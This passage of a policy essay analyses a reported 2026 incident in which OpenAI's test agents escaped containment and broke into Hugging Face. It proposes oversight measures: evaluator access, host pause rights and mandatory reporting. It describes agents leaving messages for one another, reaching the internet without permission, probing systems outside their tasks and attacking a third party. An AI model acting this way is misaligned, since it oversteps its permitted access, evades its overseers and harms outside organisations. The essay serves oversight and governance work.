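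It is also hard to tell what a host knew. OpenAI's account of how it discovered the incident mentions alerts from its own monitoring and its contacts with Hugging Face, but no warning from a cloud company. A host could have noticed something and kept quiet, or told OpenAI without being mentioned. More likely it saw very little, because billing records cannot show whether an agent is doing its assigned task or attacking someone.

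OpenAI itself had known much more for weeks. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect its models with the attack until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

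Identity checks would have made no difference, since every host knows who OpenAI is. A published framework would not have helped much either, because OpenAI already had one.

An independent evaluator might have helped, since about six weeks passed between the first signs and the break-in. OpenAI later found that the agents had tried to probe systems outside their tasks more often as one of the model's training runs went on, and an evaluator with access to those records could have asked why. But an evaluator whose only job was to assess models before release would have had no reason to look, because this model was for internal use.

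The review after the incident shows why scope matters. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an independent research firm, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reason may be harmless, since the break-in took place that week and the two organisations still filled 91 pages. But those dates exclude the signs in May and the decision of 27 June, which an embedded evaluator should be free to examine.

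Checkpoint tests for dangerous abilities could have made matters worse. OpenAI was already measuring the model's hacking ability when the agents escaped, and it had reduced the safeguards to see everything the model could do. More such tests would create more opportunities for an escape, unless evaluators ran them somewhere better isolated. Testing whether the model respects limits would probably have been more useful than measuring its hacking ability again. The fourth clause should therefore cover behaviour as well as ability, and specify where the tests take place.

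A host's right to pause would have been useless unless someone had told the host about the problem. It would also have had to cover more than training, because the agents escaped during tests. OpenAI could have stopped those tests at any time. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved, but only after the damage.

A further clause, which could have made the biggest difference, would require a developer to tell its evaluator within a day when a model gets around its containment controls, and to pause the work until someone outside the team agrees to restart it. On 27 June this would have taken the decision away from the staff on call. We can't know whether an outsider would have decided differently, especially as OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for its response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

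OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for itself. When staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. If it wrote the 30-minute rule into its cloud contracts, a host would have a specific promise to enforce, and OpenAI could no longer relax the rule on its own.
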